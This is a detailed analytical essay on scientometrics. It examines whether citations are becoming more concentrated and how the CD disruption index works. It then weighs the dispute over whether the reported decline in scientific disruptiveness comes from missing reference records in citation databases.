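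Both studies also used an unsuitable measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of the citations. If ten papers share the citations equally, the index is 0.1, and if a hundred do, it is 0.01. The index therefore falls as the number of papers grows, even if citations remain equally shared. Larivière and colleagues noted that it rose during both world wars, when scientists published fewer papers.

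Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, later showed how much depends on the method. One approach takes all the papers from a given year and counts the citations they receive afterwards. The other takes all the references that authors make in a given year and counts how often each earlier paper appears. Either can include uncited papers or leave them out. Using the same journals from 1980 to 2020, the researchers found these changes in the Gini coefficient:

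| Approach | Uncited papers included | Uncited papers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received by one year's papers | Fell by 5 to 8% | Fell by up to 2.5% |
| References made in one year | Fell by 5 to 8% | Rose by 4 to 7% |

Concentration rises only in the bottom right cell, and Chu and Evans appear to have used that combination. Most of the disagreement comes from papers that would once have gone uncited but now receive one or two citations. Excluding self-citations, 34% of papers from 1980 received no citations within ten years, compared with 11% of papers from 2010. This change lowers measured inequality when uncited papers are included, but raises it when they are left out, because the newly cited papers then join the bottom of the list and make the rest look further ahead.

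Kozlowski and colleagues argue that uncited papers belong in the count because journals accepted them and they are part of the scholarly record. That is reasonable when measuring how much of the literature scientists use. But one citation in ten years is little attention, and every paper in a field could be cited once without weakening the dominance of its established papers. The share of citations that goes to the top papers is more relevant to that dominance, and uncited papers do not affect the total number of citations. Among papers published in the same year, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the top 1% consistently received about 10% of the citations, while the top 10%'s share over two years fell from 50% to 44%.

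Varga (2022), in *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers*, found that a growing proportion of the literature receives at least a few citations, while citations also concentrate more at the top, a trend that goes back to 1970. A paper's past citations have also become a better guide to its future ones. Varga takes this as a sign that new findings have a harder time resurfacing, which fits the idea of entrenchment. But higher citation counts also make past citations a better guide, because luck plays a smaller part in them.

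### Inequality among scientists

Citations can become more concentrated among scientists without becoming more concentrated among papers. A 2021 study by Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen covered about 26 million articles and 4 million authors, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The most-cited 1% of authors received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015, as Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reports. Over the same period, collaboration increased, with more authors per paper, and the most-cited scientists published more. If a scientist goes from five papers a year to ten and each paper still gets 20 citations, the scientist's total doubles although no paper is cited more than before.

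Sun, Caccioli and Livan (2023), in *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers*, compared only scientists who started in the same year. They ranked each group by citations to papers from its members' first five years, then by citations to papers from their next five. Among groups that started between 1986 and 2008, scientists in later groups changed rank more, which is a more hopeful trend. Citation inequality within groups fell until the group that started in 2003, then rose again. Throughout the period, scientists in the top tenth were unusually likely to stay there.

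Both studies can be right. If established scientists pull ahead of newcomers while newcomers become more equal among themselves, inequality rises overall but falls among those who started in the same year. But Sun and colleagues could follow only the roughly 20% of authors who published in both periods, so their result would leave out anyone whom crowding drove out of science early.

### The age of cited work

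If fields are focusing more on their established papers, their references should be getting older. Evans found that online access led authors to cite newer work, but Larivière and colleagues point to their earlier study, in which the average age of cited literature rose. A study by He and colleagues also found that the oldest references have grown older.

Average age depends on growth as well as on preference, however. Suppose the chance that an author cites a given paper falls by about 10% with each year of its age, and the literature grows at a steady rate $g$. The average age of references is then roughly

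$$\text{average age} = \frac{1}{0.10 + g}$$

At 7% growth the average age of references is 5.9 years, and at 3% it is 7.7, because there are fewer new papers to cite. References therefore get older when growth slows, even if researchers' preferences stay the same. Larivière and colleagues note that this happened during the world wars. Faster growth should likewise make references younger, so references that get older while growth holds steady or speeds up are a better sign of entrenchment.

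*The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing so far to a replication of Chu and Evans. It looked for this pattern in 16 collections of papers from 1980 to 2019, mostly from OpenAlex, an open database of research. For each year, the study identified the smallest set of papers that together received 80% of the citations. The average age of the papers in this set rose by almost five years over the period. The top 50 papers also changed less from year to year, and the Gini coefficient rose in every collection.

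Most of these collections cover narrow topics, such as cryptography or food security, and average a few thousand papers a year or fewer. The rankings became steadier in these much smaller areas too, which partly answers the objection that Chu and Evans's subjects were too broad. But Houssard and colleagues did not correct for luck, and citations per paper increased throughout.

Houssard and colleagues considered only papers published since 1980, which may cause another problem. If this limit also applied to the papers being cited, no paper in the 1985 ranking could be more than five years old, while one in the 2019 ranking could be 39. The top papers would then get older automatically, and the early rankings would contain only young papers, which tend to rise and fall quickly. Chu and Evans's data start in 1960, so their time trend could have the same flaw. Their estimate for field size is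 safer because they also compared subjects within the same year.

To isolate the effect of growth, Houssard and colleagues built a simulation in which each new paper gives about 80% of its references to papers that already have citations, in proportion to how many they have. The rest go to papers without any, which stay available for only two years. The faster the simulated literature grew, the more concentrated its citations became and the less its top papers changed. In Price's model, by contrast, the speed of growth doesn't affect how unequal citations become. Houssard and colleagues attribute their result to new papers arriving in such large numbers that each gets too few early citations to compete with the top papers. They say they cannot estimate how strong this effect is in real science.

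The simulation also differs from Chu and Evans's explanation in predicting entrenchment when a field is growing fast rather than when it is large. In a field that has published 100,000 papers every year for decades, the top papers should be firmly entrenched if size is the cause, and less so if growth is. Chu and Evans have released the size, Gini coefficient and rank correlation for every subject and year, so other researchers could check this now. Removing the effect of luck from the rankings would be harder, because it would require drawing equal numbers of citations from small and large fields before ranking their papers, and the records of individual papers are available only from Clarivate.

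## How the disruption index works and the decline it recorded

Gini coefficients and rankings describe how a field divides its attention, but they don't show whether a new paper replaces older ones or adds to them. In 2017, Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the CD index to measure this difference in patents. In *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), Leibel and Bornmann trace the idea to studies of industry that found some new technologies make firms' existing skills useless while others make them more valuable. Funk and Owen-Smith considered this a matter of degree, so they wanted a score rather than two categories.

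### Scoring a single paper

To score a paper, called the focal paper, researchers count three groups of later documents:

- $F$: those that cite the focal paper but none of its references
- $B$: those that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references
- $R$: those that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper

$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}$$

Suppose four later papers cite only the focal paper, three cite both it and its references, and three cite only the references. The score is (4 - 3)/(4 + 3 + 3) = 0.1, which is slightly disruptive. If two of the first four had also cited one of the references, the score would be (2 - 5)/10 = -0.3, although the focal paper would have seven citations either way.

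*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) illustrates the index with two papers that led to Nobel Prizes. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA has a score of 0.62 after five years (its CD5). Their double helix replaced an earlier triple-helix model, which later biologists had little reason to cite. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, has a CD5 of -0.22 because physicists who cited it often cited the earlier work too. Each paper received over a hundred citations in five years, so citation counts alone would not distinguish them.

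A paper's disruption score changes as citations come in. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* that the score can take ten years or more to settle. They give Watson and Crick's paper a score of 0.96.

### What happens without R

One variant of the index leaves out $R$ and divides $F - B$ by $F + B$. The table compares the two versions. Its last two rows use an example that Leibel and Bornmann take from earlier work.

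| F | B | R | CD index | Variant without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3 | 93 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | -0.80 | -0.80 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | -0.40 | -0.80 |

A large $R$ means that many authors still use the older work without the focal paper, so it ought to lower the score. It does so in the second row, but in the fourth row it raises the score from -0.80 to -0.40, making a consolidating paper look less consolidating. Leibel and Bornmann consider this inconsistency a serious threat to the index's validity.

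Dropping $R$ removes the problem, but the variant then reflects only what a paper's citers cite, and not whether other papers still cite its references. A paper cited by four others, none of which cites its references, scores 1 on the variant even if thousands of other papers still cite those references. The full CD index would put it close to 0.

Lin and colleagues show how the two are related:

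$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B} \times \frac{1}{1 + R/(F + B)}$$

In the first row, this is 0.14 × 0.7 = 0.1. The second factor is usually tiny, because most papers cite at least one work that is cited far more than they are. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper. Most CD scores are therefore very close to 0, and a few high scores can have a large effect on an average.

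Another variant, DI5, counts a later paper as building on the references only if it cites at least five of them, so one very famous reference cannot determine the score.

### The recorded decline

Park and colleagues computed CD5 for 25 million Web of Science papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. The average fell in every broad field. These are the fields with the smallest and largest percentage declines:

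| | Average CD5 at the start | Average CD5 in 2010 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences (from 1945) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences (from 1945) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications (from 1980) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical (from 1980) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The regression tables in the supplement imply that the average for all papers fell from 0.28 in 1945 to 0.11 in 1960, 0.07 in 1980 and 0.01 in 2010. Nearly two thirds of this decline came in the first 15 years. Since about 1980 the decline has been modest in the physical and life sciences, and the averages for patents seem to have leveled off after 2000.

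The early averages are suspiciously high. No paper can score above 1, so an average of 0.52 means that at least 52% of social science papers from 1945 had positive scores. I find it hard to believe that over half of them made earlier work less relevant. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee noticed that perfect scores were especially common before 1960 and wondered whether the structure of the citation data had changed. A paper whose database record lists no references gets a perfect score as soon as anyone cites it, because the index has no references to look for in the citing papers.

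Park and colleagues found similar declines in four other collections, covering 20 million papers, and somewhat steeper ones when they counted citations for ten years or longer. The decline also appeared in two alternative versions of the index, including one without $R$. It appeared among papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* too, so a growing number of poor papers is unlikely to have caused it.

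They also adjusted for changes in publishing. Depending on the controls, the estimated fall in papers' CD5 between 1945 and 2010 ranged from 0.22 to 0.41, compared with 0.27 with no controls. The largest estimate came from the model that held constant field size and the average numbers of references and authors. So the growth of fields doesn't seem to explain the decline, although the wide range suggests that the estimated size of the decline depends heavily on the model.

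In another check, they shuffled citations at random while preserving how many each paper made and received, and the ages of the cited works. Papers scored lower in the real network than in the shuffled ones, and the gap widened over time. One referee objected that this showed only that citations are not random, which everyone knew. The widening is more informative than the gap itself, since it suggests that something besides the number of citations changed. None of these checks can rule out missing references as a cause of the decline.

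Park and colleagues doubt that scientists are running out of easy discoveries, because different fields would probably not run out at similar rates. This argument is reasonable, but a change in record-keeping or citation habits could also affect all fields at once.

### Changes in wording

Park and colleagues looked for the same trend in the wording of titles. They divided the number of different words in a field's titles each year by the total number of words. From 1945 to 2010, this ratio fell by 76.5% in the social sciences and by 88% in technology, with other fields in between. New combinations of words also became a smaller share of all combinations.

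This evidence avoids the problem of missing references, but a field's growth can distort it because longer texts repeat more words. If vocabulary grows with the square root of the total number of words, a field whose titles contain 100 times as many words will have a 90% lower ratio of distinct words to total words, even if its authors are as inventive as ever. The share of new combinations should also fall as a field grows, because earlier authors have already used more of them.

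The most common verbs in titles also changed. In 1950 they included "produce", "form", "prepare" and "measure", while in 2010 they included "improve", "enhance", "use" and "include". Park and colleagues see a shift from discovering things to improving and applying them. But a referee pointed out that "produce" can mean making something for the first time or making a familiar thing in bulk. Verbs such as "prepare" are also common in chemistry, so a change in the mix of fields could partly explain the shift in verbs.

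### A falling average and a steady number

The number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed over the decades, even though the average disruption score fell. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 50 score 0.8 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.04. If the field grows to 10,000 papers a year and still has 50 that score 0.8, the average drops by 90%, to 0.004.

This has two possible explanations. Growth may have just added useful but routine papers, which would lower the average without hindering breakthroughs. Or there may be a limit on how many disruptive works can succeed at once, which Park and colleagues call a "carrying capacity". The second explanation fits Chu and Evans's theory of overloaded readers. The index alone cannot distinguish them, because a neglected breakthrough and a routine paper can both score close to 0.

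Chu and Evans's estimates suggest diminishing returns rather than a fixed limit. In larger fields, a smaller share of new papers rank among the most disruptive 5%, but the number that do still rises, from 88 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 600 in a field with 100,000.

Park and colleagues' finding that a larger stock of papers went with more disruption is in doubt, because the text and the regression table in their supplement give opposite signs for this relationship, for both papers and patents. The study is therefore poor evidence that science can accumulate papers without becoming less disruptive.

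If the table is right, its result for papers weakly supports Chu and Evans. The comparison accounts for each paper's field and year, and one of its measures of growth is field size. A tenfold increase in field size lowers CD5 by about 0.01, assuming the usual natural logarithms. That is very small compared with the total fall of 0.27 since 1945, but by 2010 the average was only about 0.01, so even a small effect could matter for recent papers.

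They favor the explanation that scientists now use a narrower range of earlier work. Citations to the top 1% of papers and authors' citations to their own work both increased, and papers in fields that cited more diverse work were more disruptive. But on their diversity scale, which has a maximum of 1, the average field scored 0.98 in a typical year, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Differences this small could easily reflect something else about the fields.

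### Team size and the age of a field

Another possible cause is the growth of research teams. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to disrupt, drawing on older and less popular ideas, while large teams developed recent and popular ones. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2019.

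Later studies disagree about whether small teams are more disruptive than large ones. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after controlling for other differences between papers. Lin and colleagues replied that a five-year citation window understates how disruptive small teams are, because their papers take longer to gain recognition. Using the same statistical model, they found that small teams were more disruptive once papers had ten or more years to gather citations.

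Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute larger teams' lower scores to their longer reference lists. When a paper cites more works, later authors have more chances to cite one of them alongside it, which lowers its score. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher, whether they counted citations for 2 years or 30. But random deletion may overcorrect, because if a paper depended on 40 earlier works, deleting most of them hides that dependence and raises its score.

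Lin and colleagues also controlled for the number of references, so reference lists alone don't explain the disagreement. One difference is that Lin's team compared papers with equal numbers of citations, while Huang and Xie did not. Papers by large teams usually receive more citations, which could raise their disruption scores. Because the sign of the effect depends on such choices, team size is a weak explanation for the historical decline.

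The age of a field may matter too. In 2022, Singh and colleagues reported that disruption was highest in the early stages of 175 research fields, which fits the idea that fields settle down as they mature. But the first papers in a new field often have to cite work from other fields. Later papers in the field may have little reason to cite that work, so the first papers could score high almost automatically. Fields also tend to grow as they age, so the pattern doesn't separate the effect of age from that of size.

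### Testing the index against experts

If the index measures innovation, it should agree with experts on which papers were important departures from earlier work. In a survey that Lin and colleagues reanalyzed, 20 scholars gave 190 responses naming disruptive and consolidating papers in their fields. The papers they called disruptive averaged 0.21 on the index, which is in the top 1% of all papers, and those they called consolidating averaged -0.011. This agreement is encouraging, but scholars naturally name clear and famous cases, so the survey offers little evidence about ordinary papers, which are nearly all of the papers in the average that Park and colleagues tracked.

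Tests of the index against Nobel Prize-winning papers have had mixed results. Leibel and Bornmann report that in later work by Wu, Wang and Evans, 877 prize-winning papers had an average score of 0.10, among the top 2%. But when Wei and colleagues compared 557 prize-winning papers with others from the same journals, the averages were almost identical, at 0.236 and 0.239. Prizes are a poor test because they also reward consolidating work. For example, the experiment that created a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted decades earlier, won a Nobel Prize, but the paper reporting it scores -0.58.

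Lists of milestone papers have a similar weakness, but researchers can use them to compare versions of the index. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments to physics papers by experts* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) used papers that the editors of *Physical Review Letters* had chosen as milestones. The milestones averaged about 0.15 higher on the original index than similar papers in the journal, but the DI5 version identified them better.

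Deng and Zeng added review articles, which summarize earlier work and should therefore look consolidating. The table gives average percentile ranks from their study, as Leibel and Bornmann report them, with 100 as the most disruptive:

| | CD index | DI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone papers | 64 | 84 |
| Nobel Prize papers | 70 | 87 |
| Review articles | 65 | 59 |

On the original index, reviews ranked as high as milestone papers. Researchers often cite a review instead of the papers it summarizes, and the index counts this convenience the same way as a change of ideas. DI5 separated reviews from milestones much better, perhaps because one or two shared references no longer determine the result.

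Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, compared the index with labels that biologists and medical researchers had given to papers. Bornmann's team had predicted whether papers with each of eight labels would score high or low. The original index matched five predictions, and the DI5 variant matched six. Papers labeled "new finding" scored lower on the original index, although a new finding can support an old theory.

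Huang and Xie's tests were even less favorable. For six lists of prizes and breakthroughs, they estimated how often a recognized paper would score higher than another paper chosen at random, where 50% is chance. With the original index, the figure was 79% for the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but only 40% for physics milestones and 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. The physics result does not necessarily contradict Bornmann and Tekles. Bornmann and Tekles compared averages, which a few very high scores can raise, and their comparison papers were similar ones from the same journal.

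Huang and Xie's measure scores a paper against each of its references and averages the scores. It achieved 94 to 98% on all six lists, but probably in part because it favors highly cited papers. For example, a paper that shares 10% of its citations with a reference that has 200 citations scores 0.73 against that reference if the paper has 1,000 citations, but only 0.04 if it has 10. Prize-winning papers are usually highly cited, and Leibel and Bornmann note that simple citation counts also identify them well. A good measure of disruption would need to separate innovative papers from equally cited conventional ones.

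A breakthrough may also require more than disruption. In *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) studied patents by members of the US National Inventors Hall of Fame and found that impact, novelty and disruptiveness all had to be high, because strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. The CD index measures only disruptiveness, so a patent that few people noticed can still score high.

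### Citation as a social practice

Some critics think no adjustment to the formula will help. The index treats a shared citation as a sign of intellectual dependence and a missing one as a sign of independence. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that the index is used to infer relationships between ideas from relationships between citations, and that the score becomes noisier as more citations reflect no such relationship.

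Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that citing is a social practice. Authors cite to acknowledge a debt, but also to persuade readers or to use a well-known paper as a symbol. Authors who stop citing an older work may have rejected its ideas, or may just prefer a more recent or local source. Larrègue and Gingras conclude that the index records changes in bibliographies, and that researchers should define innovation before trying to measure it.

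Larrègue and Gingras's best evidence comes from the data of a 2026 study that linked aging scientists to less disruptive research. Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers scoring above 0, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 34.3% for India and 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or underfunded research systems may have different citation habits, or may cite local work in place of internationally known work. Either explanation seems far more likely than Iraq producing the world's most disruptive research.

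They also point out that a paper with only three citations can score 0.33, if two later papers cite it without its references and one cites it with them. This example is less convincing because the score is 0.33 only when $R$ is 0. If another 100 papers cited only the references, the score would be 1/103, or about 0.01.

Lin and colleagues had already defended the index. They argue that it measures displacement, meaning how far a paper has replaced its most-cited reference as the answer to the same question, though they accept that it does not measure how inventive a paper is in isolation. Watson and Crick's most-cited reference, for example, was the triple-helix paper. Among 49,077 highly cited and disruptive papers, they found that 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the newer papers addressed the same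 questions as those references.

Chance is a weak comparison, though, because scientists mostly cite their own fields whether or not their work replaces anything. Highly cited papers with low CD scores would be a better comparison group. The high scores of review articles also show that a paper can displace earlier work in citations without offering a better answer.

The defense is strongest for famous papers, where experts can check whether the older work really lost its place, and weaker for averages over millions of papers. Lin and colleagues suggest counting how many papers score above 0 instead of averaging the scores, because this reduces the influence of long reference lists. But whether a score is above 0 depends only on whether $F$ is larger than $B$, so Larrègue and Gingras's barely cited paper counts as much as the double helix paper. The same measure ranks Iraq and Nigeria first.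 Comparing 1945 with 2010 carries the same risk as comparing countries, because citation habits and the completeness of the records also differ between those years.

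## Missing records: how much of the decline is a data error?

The CD index works only if the database lists a paper's references. The focal paper in the earlier worked example, with $F = 4$, $B = 3$ and $R = 3$, scored 0.1. Suppose the database has lost its reference list. The three papers that cited both it and its references now seem to cite only the focal paper, so $F$ rises from 4 to 7 and $B$ falls to 0. The three that cited only the references drop out, so $R$ is also 0:

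$$CD = \frac{7 - 0}{7 + 0 + 0} = 1$$

A record with no references has no score until a later paper cites it, and then it scores exactly 1, whatever the original counts were.

Losing part of a reference list can also raise the score. Suppose two of the three "both" papers and two of the three "references only" papers cited none of the remaining references. The counts become $F = 6$, $B = 1$ and $R = 1$, and the score is 5/8, or 0.63.

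Because older records have more gaps, both errors could make average disruptiveness seem to fall over time.

### The papers that scored exactly 1

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) shows that two charts in Park and colleagues' 2023 study left out every document with a disruptiveness score of 1. A fault in the plotting software dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents from the charts, although the study's averages included them.

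These papers were only 4.3% of the total, but each had a perfect score of 1, so together they added 0.043 to the average score. In their reply to the critics, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) give the average for all papers as 0.040. The other 96% must therefore average about zero, so a change in the share of perfect scores can easily dominate the trend.

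When Holst and colleagues removed every document that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. As Park and colleagues point out, this test removes too much, because it also drops documents that scored 1 with their references intact. The Web of Science data that Holst's team had did not show how many references each paper made, so they repeated the analysis on about 40 million papers from SciSciNet, an open database. Of the 8.9 million papers that scored 1, 97% were zero-reference records, and removing only those records flattened the curve in much the same way. Among patents that scored 1, 78% were zero-reference records.

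Holst and colleagues then looked up the original documents for 100 zero-reference papers and 100 zero-reference patents. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. The other seven papers were four lists of abstracts, a technical report, a news article and a conference paper that mentioned earlier work without formally citing it. None looks like a breakthrough with no earlier work to cite. But the papers came from SciSciNet, and the team had to draw 238 to find 100 they could open, so the sample is weak evidence about Web of Science.

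### Why the original controls missed the problem

Park and colleagues' 2023 regression accounted for the number of references, but it treated each extra reference as changing the score by the same amount. When Holst and colleagues fitted this model to SciSciNet, they estimated that each extra reference lowered the score by about 0.005. The model therefore predicted that a paper with no references would score 0.005 higher than a similar paper with one, but the real difference was close to 1.

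Holst and colleagues added a variable that marks zero-reference records, which lets the model give those records their own baseline score. The model then explained 95% of the variation in scores for papers, up from 15%, and 52% for patents, up from 10%. In SciSciNet, the CD index therefore mostly measured whether the database had a record's reference list. The estimated decline shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers and from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents.

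### The authors' reply

Park and colleagues ran the critics' regression on their own data and found that CD5 still fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They consider the decline for papers large because it is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131), and because a rise of that size would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile.

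Neither comparison is very reassuring. Most scores are so close to 0 that a small change moves a paper past many others in the ranking. Wei and colleagues also found that prize-winning papers scored about the same as other papers in the same journals, so the gap may partly reflect the journals they appeared in.

Park and colleagues make a stronger criticism of SciSciNet. In the critics' sample, 23.1% of papers scored 1, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science. Park and colleagues matched most of the sample to another database that records document types, and found that 20% of the matched works were not research. These included at least 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and similar items, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. Non-research works fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Zero-reference records could therefore have become rarer in SciSciNet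 because the mix of documents changed, rather than because the database made fewer errors.

Even then, the SciSciNet decline would not be real, because an editorial that scores 1 is no more disruptive than a research paper whose reference list is missing. But Park and colleagues had restricted their data to research articles, so they had already removed most of this material. They also found 48 of the critics' 100 hand-checked papers in Web of Science, which had recorded the references properly for 45. The other three were outside the 2023 study's sample because they were not in English or not research articles. The 93% error rate therefore does not apply to Web of Science.

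Web of Science has gaps of its own, however. Park and colleagues compared 23.6 million papers that appear in both databases:

| | References in Web of Science | None in Web of Science |
|---|---|---|
| References in SciSciNet | 76.3% | 1.2% |
| None in SciSciNet | 19.1% | 3.4% |

The table shows that Web of Science is far more complete. But it has no references for 4.6% of these papers. SciSciNet lists references for about a quarter of those, so unless SciSciNet is wrong, at least that share of the blanks in Web of Science are errors. Some of the papers with blanks may be document types that the 2023 study left out. However, the comparison counts references to works outside Web of Science, which the CD index can't use, so it understates how many papers the index would treat as having no references.

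Park and colleagues also say they kept zero-reference papers on purpose, because some foundational work has nothing to cite. Their examples include Dennis Gabor's invention of holography and Leo Kanner's clinical definition of autism. These are good reasons to check such papers before deleting them, but they don't justify giving each one a perfect score, because the index can't distinguish Gabor's paper from an ordinary one whose reference list is missing.

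### The dispute over Web of Science

The critics have since answered the objection to SciSciNet. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026), Holst says that his team reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that the critique holds there too. Russell Funk, who co-wrote the 2023 study, replies that the team did this improperly.

In their preprint, Park and colleagues explain that their public files left out the paper identifiers, regression variables and shuffled-network scores because of Web of Science's license, and that the critics never requested them. They add that when the journal's editors asked, the critics acknowledged using data from a third party. They also object that the critics' chart has no coefficients or significance tests.

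These complaints about transparency are fair, and outsiders can't settle them without access to the database. But the main question doesn't depend on the reconstruction, because Park and colleagues used the original data for their own estimate of a 0.082 fall. Their 2023 models, which lacked the zero-reference variable, put the fall at between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the other controls. By their own figures, then, accounting for these records removes between 63% and 80% of the decline.

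Adding the variable also changes the timing of the decline. In the original averages, scores fell by about 0.21 between 1945 and 1980 and by 0.06 over the next thirty years. With it, they fell by 0.05 and 0.03 over the same periods. The decline is then slow throughout, without the steep early drop in the original chart.

### What shuffled citations can show

The other disputed test is the 2023 study's comparison of real citations with shuffled ones, in which the gap between their scores seemed to widen. To shuffle the citations, a computer repeatedly picks two and swaps their targets, so that if A cites B and C cites D, A now cites D and C cites B. It keeps the swap only if the two citing papers share a publication year and the two cited papers do too.

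Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost exactly as it did in the real network when the networks were shuffled. A paper with no references still has none after shuffling, so it scores 1 in both networks. They also found that the gap between the two averages had narrowed. Park and colleagues had divided each paper's gap by the standard deviation of its scores across ten shuffled networks, and this standard deviation was shrinking. If the gap falls from 0.06 to 0.04 while the standard deviation falls from 0.03 to 0.01, their measure doubles from 2 to 4. The increase in their measure is therefore much weaker evidence of a real change than it first appeared.

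Park and colleagues reply that shuffling preserves more than the zero-reference records. Each cited work keeps its citation total, so $R$ stays about the same. $B$, however, nearly vanishes, because a random paper will rarely cite both the focal paper and one of its references. In a shuffled network, the score is therefore roughly

$$CD \approx \frac{F}{F + R}$$

The CD index falls whenever papers' references attract more citations, even if no record is missing. Park and colleagues are right that the decline in the shuffled data can't prove that zero-reference records are to blame. But their argument also implies that rising citation totals can lower the index without any change in how scientists choose their references. A separate objection about citation inflation is based on this possibility.

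They propose using the variant without $R$ instead. On that measure, the real average falls and the shuffled average stays flat. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If $B$ is close to 0, then $(F - B)/(F + B)$ is close to 1 for nearly every cited paper in every year, so the shuffled average almost has to stay flat.

A more useful check is to add each paper's scores in the shuffled networks to the critics' regression. The remaining decline is 0.044 for papers and 0.068 for patents.

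### How much of the decline remains

The estimates from the two teams are closer than their conclusions:

| Data | Fall in CD5, original kind of model | With the zero-reference variable | With shuffled scores as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, SciSciNet, 1944–2011 | 0.16 | 0.04 | |
| Papers, Web of Science, 1945–2010 | 0.22 to 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Park and colleagues accept that the plotting fault occurred, but say it affected only two chart panels and none of their calculations. Both teams' regressions show a smaller decline that is still statistically significant. The teams disagree about whether the remaining decline is large, whether it is real, and whether records with zero references belong in the analysis.

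Park and colleagues fault Holst and colleagues for judging the remaining trend by eye and ignoring the significant decline in their own table. They are right that a decline of 0.04 is not zero. But significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and with 22 million papers, even a very small decline would be significant. The standard error of the 0.082 estimate is 0.0017, so a fall of 0.006 would have passed the same test. A significance test also can't detect errors that affect old records more than new ones, and the two teams are arguing about those errors.

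Other measures provide better evidence that the decline is real. Park and colleagues excluded all zero-reference papers from SciSciNet and ranked the rest by disruptiveness. The average paper's rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, about as much as the average age of references rose. Four alternative measures, including DI5, also declined in both SciSciNet and Web of Science.

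However, all of these tests keep papers whose reference lists are partly missing. A 1950 paper with 3 of its 20 references on record passes the filter, and its score may still be too high. The 2023 study controls for the number of references that point outside the database, which helps, but a regression can only roughly correct a score computed from an incomplete list.

Park and colleagues also appeal to the number of studies that agree with them. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 105 studies, most of which report a decline. INSEAD describes the evidence as more than 100 independent studies, but this overstates their independence. Park, Leahey and Funk helped write the inventory, and it includes their reply to Holst. At least 27 of the studies used SciSciNet or its source database, the Microsoft Academic Graph. If SciSciNet's missing references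 undermine the critique, they also weaken any of those studies that did not exclude zero-reference papers. Studies that dealt with the problem directly are more persuasive. According to Park and colleagues, Yu and colleagues did so for 114 million papers in three databases, including Web of Science, and still found a decline.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on August 12, 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted theirs. The critique's title became more cautious between the 2024 preprint, where dataset artifacts were "the hidden drivers" of the decline, and the published version, where they "can partially drive" it. In the announcement from the critics' university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), Vincent Ginis, who led the research, still says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though he adds that this does not mean science is becoming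 more groundbreaking. For Web of Science papers, "most of the decline" fits the estimates better than either "partially" or "almost the entire".

### Patents and the 1976 cutoff

Patents allow a clearer test, because researchers know exactly which references are missing and can restore many of them. Park and colleagues used data that began in 1976 and ignored citations to anything earlier. They therefore counted a 1980 patent's references only to the previous four years, but a 2010 patent's references to the previous 34.

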